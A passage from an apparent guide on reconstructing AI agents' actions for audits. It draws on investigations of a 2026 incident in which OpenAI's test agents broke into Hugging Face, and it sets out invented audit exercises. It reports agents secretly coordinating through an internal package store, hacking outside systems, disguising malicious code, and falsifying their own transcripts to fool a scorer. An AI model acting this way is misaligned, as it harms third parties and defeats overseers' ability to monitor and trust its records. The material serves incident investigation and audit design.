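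Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists that as the date the Act became generally applicable. The July amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

The practical effect of Article 86 before 2 December 2027 is less certain, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amendment's exemption for most high-risk systems already on the market might also apply. A company could cite the postponement and the exemption to refuse an explanation today, and the applicant could reply that the amendment did not change the date of Article 86.

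Explanations that the law requires can still omit what a challenger needs. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform, in the EU's public database. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. A language model classified the statements and Brandes checked its work, so the counts are rough. The database also has no field for how to challenge a restriction, although the law requires platforms to give users that information.

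## What incidents and exercises show about reconstruction in practice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigations that followed show how reconstruction works when nobody designed the records for an audit. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

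Three organisations have described what the agents did, each from different records. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these from the logs of a code sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the agents had used. OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) draws on the company's own systems and goes back to April. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside review of records that OpenAI supplied. Two of its three investigators were staff at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

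### What the investigators received

The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, and their account changed each time:

| Visit | Records they had | Effect on their account |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | At first about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries; later about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Too little time and too many gaps for confident conclusions |
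| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts | They began matching messages to their writers and found that most of the writers were missing |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping the first | They could follow most of the activity, and found that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. To test this selection, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board, 15 of which concerned the attack. They could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of the 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts behind METR's second draft held about 30% of the agents' activity.

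For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board's location. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. They attributed six more to an agent in the set and could not trace the last one. METR concluded that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, 93 successes are compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%.

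The fuller set filled gaps and also corrected mistakes. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many others. An auditor who had stopped in early August would have misunderstood who was giving the instructions.

This supports the advice that auditors should choose which records they see. When they can't, they can take a random sample from one record and look for each item in another, for example by checking a sample of the mail gateway's deliveries against the agent's log. The comparison is weaker if one party supplies both records. The investigators could request data but could not collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

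### Reading more than 70,000 messages

The records were far too long for three people to read. The message board had 1.2 million entries, mainly because agents split files into fragments and posted each one separately. Programs sorted most of the entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The transcripts contained each agent's actions and written reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

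The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They ran twelve searches of all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. The model listed relevant passages and rated their importance. Other agents wrote up the findings in well over a thousand pages, and the investigators read selected passages themselves. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The count of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches, so it depends on a model's classification.

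The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents could also be too charitable. When an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the code.

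GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation because it ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but could not rule this out. An auditor could have another company's model recheck a sample of the findings, but the audited firm might refuse to let a competitor's model read its unredacted transcripts.

Auditors can measure the accuracy of their estimates by testing them against known values. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running a command that displays the date. To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times one at a time and predicted each from the known times around it. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. The largest error was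 about nine hours. Errors were largest where few times were known, and the test included few such cases. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the exact times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.

Estimates this good are enough to put the events of a five-day attack in order, but they would not show whether the 4 March email was approved four seconds before it was delivered.

### Falsified and missing records

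Some agents falsified their own transcripts. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the hidden string, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command and its output while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command to print "REAL", but the output beside it was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were obvious small-scale tests, and the transcripts showed the agents preparing them. METR could not rule out subtler cases, and its search missed at least one falsification it already knew about.

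OpenAI, by contrast, reported that no attempt it had observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. Both findings could be true if they concern different runs or different logs, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not comment. The case shows that an agent, as well as a harness, can put false output into a transcript without editing the log afterwards.

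The agents' computing environments also sometimes reset, which erased recent activity from the transcripts but left messages on the board. In its reasoning, one agent mentioned messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. The investigators found these messages in the board's records, but the transcript of the agent writing them was gone.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to edit or delete messages. METR thinks material changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them. The investigators could have tested this directly if another party had held a checkpoint from 13 July.

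The message counts also differed. A search of the transcripts found about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, many more than were on the board. METR thinks the excess came mostly from messages that agents tried to post but the system rejected, for example because they were too long. Neither count could replace the other, because the transcripts recorded every attempt to post while the board held only the messages that were accepted.

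Investigators also could not always tell why something happened. A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs, but did not confirm this.

### What OpenAI withheld

The investigators read transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, but the public sees much less. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version had more than 100, so the public report paraphrases the rest. OpenAI also removed some numbers and details of how it had trained the main model. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report.

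Readers have to trust the investigators on points they cannot check, as they would with a neutral examiner. For instance, the investigators first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board, then lowered the estimate to between 3% and 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change.

OpenAI also set the limits of the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June but reviewed almost nothing from before 7 July. The review did not cover the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, so the investigators could not rerun those agents to see whether they would act the same way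 again.

METR relied on accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face for technical details of the break-in. OpenAI (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of those events. CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI, so its check was less independent than METR's.

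A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted a neutral investigator with editorial independence and as much access as the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. METR's account partly supports this criticism. METR took no payment, but it depends on good relations with AI companies. It acknowledges that fear of discouraging future cooperation influenced its decisions about editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

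However, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them the data that exposed the gaps in their earlier drafts. A formal inquiry with legal powers might have obtained that data sooner, but it might also have started later. METR had no access to training data in this investigation and could not run the models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to have both kinds of access.

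### Same actions, different motives

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already calculated the hidden string they needed, but expected the scorer to reject it unless they appeared to have used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

The difference probably arises because Hugging Face worked from the agents' actions, while METR could also read their written reasoning. This makes METR's version better supported, although a model selected and summarised much of the reasoning for it. Hugging Face also wrote of "the agent", while METR could distinguish hundreds. This may just be a choice of words, but many agents acting through the same accounts and machines may look like one to an affected party.

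Hugging Face could establish what happened to its systems without knowing why the agents did it. The motive matters more for preventing another incident, because removing answers from the internet would not stop an agent that is looking for information about the scorer.

### From the first alert to notification

An organisation can detect an agent's activity long before it understands what the activity means. OpenAI's report makes it possible to follow this delay in some detail:

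| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no immediate response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test could continue |
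| 5 July | An alert followed an Artifactory outage | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the system offline and told its developer the next day; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer asking about its own data |
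| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere | It told Hugging Face, and made the connection public on 21 July |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face without delay once it recognised the connection, but the notice came nine days after the first intrusion on 11 July and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. A firm that reports only the time from recognition to notification can appear prompt however long it took to recognise the problem. Auditors should ask for separate dates for the effect, the first alert, the point when someone linked the activity to an agent, and the notice to the affected party.

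Most of the delay came from interpreting evidence that OpenAI already had. Staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but the incident handlers did not understand its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

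The eventual match shows how two parties' records can complement each other. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because its own investigation had identified them as stolen. It had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system and the same outside storage account. The credentials found in both investigations happened to serve as a correlation identifier. The two companies had been in contact on 17 July without making the connection, perhaps because neither had yet compared such details.

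Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring first detected the attack. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. The attack peaked on a Saturday, so slower weekend cover may have been a problem.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The claim is plausible but hard to rely on, because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened. An earlier alert also might not have been enough, since the staff who saw the June alert let the test continue. OpenAI's new procedure is more relevant here. Under it, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

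### Three kinds of exercise

An organisation can practise these decisions before an incident. The main kinds of exercise differ in how much of the real system they use:

- In a *tabletop exercise*, staff discuss an invented incident without touching any systems. The firm with the email agent might ask who can stop the deletion of logs, who holds the salts for hidden fields, and who would call the client. An exercise based on OpenAI's alert of 27 June could ask at what point someone should stop the test.
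- In a *functional drill*, staff carry out part of the work. They might export a day of the gateway's log, find the grant for one email and open its recipient field. This would reveal that the only person with access to the grant log is on holiday, which a discussion could easily miss.
- In a *live test with planted effects*, organisers cause known actions in a test system and give the records to auditors who do not know the answers. This kind of exercise measures how often the auditors are right.

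Tabletop exercises are the cheapest option and work well for problems of authority and communication, such as those at OpenAI in June, but they can't show that a log is missing the recipient. A good result in a drill could also mean only that staff can find a record quickly, even if they misinterpret it.

Several published tests contain parts of a live test. Dai and colleagues altered harness records and counted how many of the changes the readers noticed, and Hua and colleagues submitted scripted claims to an automated verifier. In METR's work with hidden timestamps, the investigators likewise compared their estimates with known answers. After the incident, OpenAI ran one of its production safeguards, a model that reviews risky tool calls, on some of the recorded runs. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That measures whether a safeguard would detect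 an attack in progress, but not whether an auditor could reconstruct it later.

### Planting known violations

Zhao and colleagues outline a live test of the whole procedure, from records to verdict, which they have not carried out. Organisers would:

1. plant known violations in an agent's activity and keep a complete reference record;
2. delete fields, whole records or the second writer's record from the auditors' copy;
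3. remove entries from the agent's log and sign the shortened version again, so that every signature is valid;
4. score correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable", false findings of violation, and the time per check.

The organisers need two sets of answers, one for what happened and one for what the supplied records can establish. Suppose they plant an email that was sent without a grant, then delete the grant log for that hour. The email broke the policy, but the right answer is "undecidable", as it was for tx-31. An auditor who answers "violation" has guessed correctly without enough evidence. The organisers should count such answers separately from false accusations, which are more harmful.

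Readers also have to consider the scores together, because an auditor can avoid every false accusation by always answering "undecidable", or catch every violation by always answering "violation". Organisers can calculate how these two strategies would score and compare the real results with them.

A benchmark by Zhao and colleagues shows why this comparison is needed. It tests rules for detecting agents with more permissions than their tasks require, using 1,187 configurations from six sources. One set of rules had a combined score of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both misses and false alarms lower the score. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The rules did better than that strategy on four sources and slightly worse on the other two, a difference that is not visible in the combined score.

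### An invented example with 40 emails

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm sets up a copy of its email system that delivers only to test mailboxes. The organisers script the model's responses so that the agent sends the 40 emails they chose, all with attachments. Fourteen of the emails break policy P-7. Each grant lasts ten minutes, the servers share a clock, and the agent's log does not name the grants.

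Two separate teams examine the same 40 emails. The full-disclosure team sees every surviving field. The restricted team sees codes in place of recipients, which match across the logs, and times rounded to the minute. It does not see which program connected to the gateway. The right answers therefore differ between the teams:

| Emails | Complied / broke P-7 | What the organisers did | Full disclosure | Restricted disclosure |
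|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18 / 6 | Left the records intact | Decidable | Decidable |
| 6 | 4 / 2 | Placed approval and delivery within the same minute | Decidable from the exact times | Undecidable |
| 4 | 0 / 4 | Removed the emails from the agent's log and signed it again | Violations, because the gateway identifies the agent's program | Undecidable, because a person might have used the account |
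| 6 | 4 / 2 | Deleted the grant log for the period | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Before either team starts, the organisers can count how many verdicts the restrictions prevent. Auditors can reach a verdict on 34 emails with full disclosure, but only 24 with restricted disclosure. Six of the ten lost verdicts are lost because the times are rounded. The firm could recover these six without revealing the exact times by having someone independent confirm which event came first.

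Suppose that the teams then produce these results:

| Invented result | Full disclosure | Restricted disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on decidable emails | 32 of 34 | 23 of 24 |
| Correct answers of "undecidable" | 4 of 6 | 13 of 16 |
| Findings of violation without enough evidence | 2 | 3 |
| Compliant emails among those findings | 1 | 0 |
| Median time per email | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |

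Each team gave the right answer for 36 of the 40 emails, but the full-disclosure team's results were more useful. Each team's errors on decidable emails all concerned violations, so the full-disclosure team established 10 of the 14 violations and the restricted team established five. An unhelpful auditor who always answered "undecidable" would have scored 6 out of 40 with full disclosure and 16 out of 40 with restricted disclosure, because that answer is correct more often when the firm withholds more.

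The restricted team's three unsupported findings all concerned emails that were missing from the agent's log. The team assumed the agent had sent them because they came from its account. The team was right each time, but in a real audit the same assumption could lead auditors to blame the agent for an email that a person sent.

The exercise should also test whether the restrictions protected anyone. The organisers could put a fictitious client's name in some of the messages and ask the restricted team to work out the name from the fields it received. If the team succeeds, the firm has lost ten verdicts without keeping the name private.

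A single exercise of this size cannot measure error rates precisely. The restricted team made no false accusations about the 26 compliant emails, but that result is compatible with a true false-accusation rate of up to about 11%. One team may also be more skilled than the other, which would distort the comparison. To check for this, the teams could swap conditions in a second round, with new emails because they would remember the first set.

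### A challenge halfway through

Halfway through the exercise, the organisers can have someone playing the client object that a hidden field would settle who sent the four unlogged emails. The restricted team should then ask the firm to open only the program identifier for those four emails. The firm opens all four, but the organisers have altered the value in one opening.

The restricted team should accept the three genuine openings, record three violations, and reject the fourth opening because it does not match its commitment, which leaves that email undecidable. The right answers for the team are now 18 compliant emails, 9 violations and 13 undecidable ones. The organisers should separately score the verdicts given before the challenge, or the new evidence could make the team's earlier guesses look justified.

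This tests the dispute procedure, including whether the team asks for the right field, how quickly the firm can find the values and salts, and whether anyone checks them. A second, unfounded challenge would test the team's judgment. The client might insist, without new evidence, that nobody approved an email even though the records contain a valid grant for it. The team should keep its verdict and explain why.

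The Hugging Face investigation suggests a harder version of the exercise, in which the organisers could divide the records between two firms and let the operator choose which ones to hand over first. A team that accepted the operator's selection might judge every email it saw correctly and still miss most of the violations. The exercise would measure whether the team samples the other firm's records, discovers how much is missing and asks for the rest.
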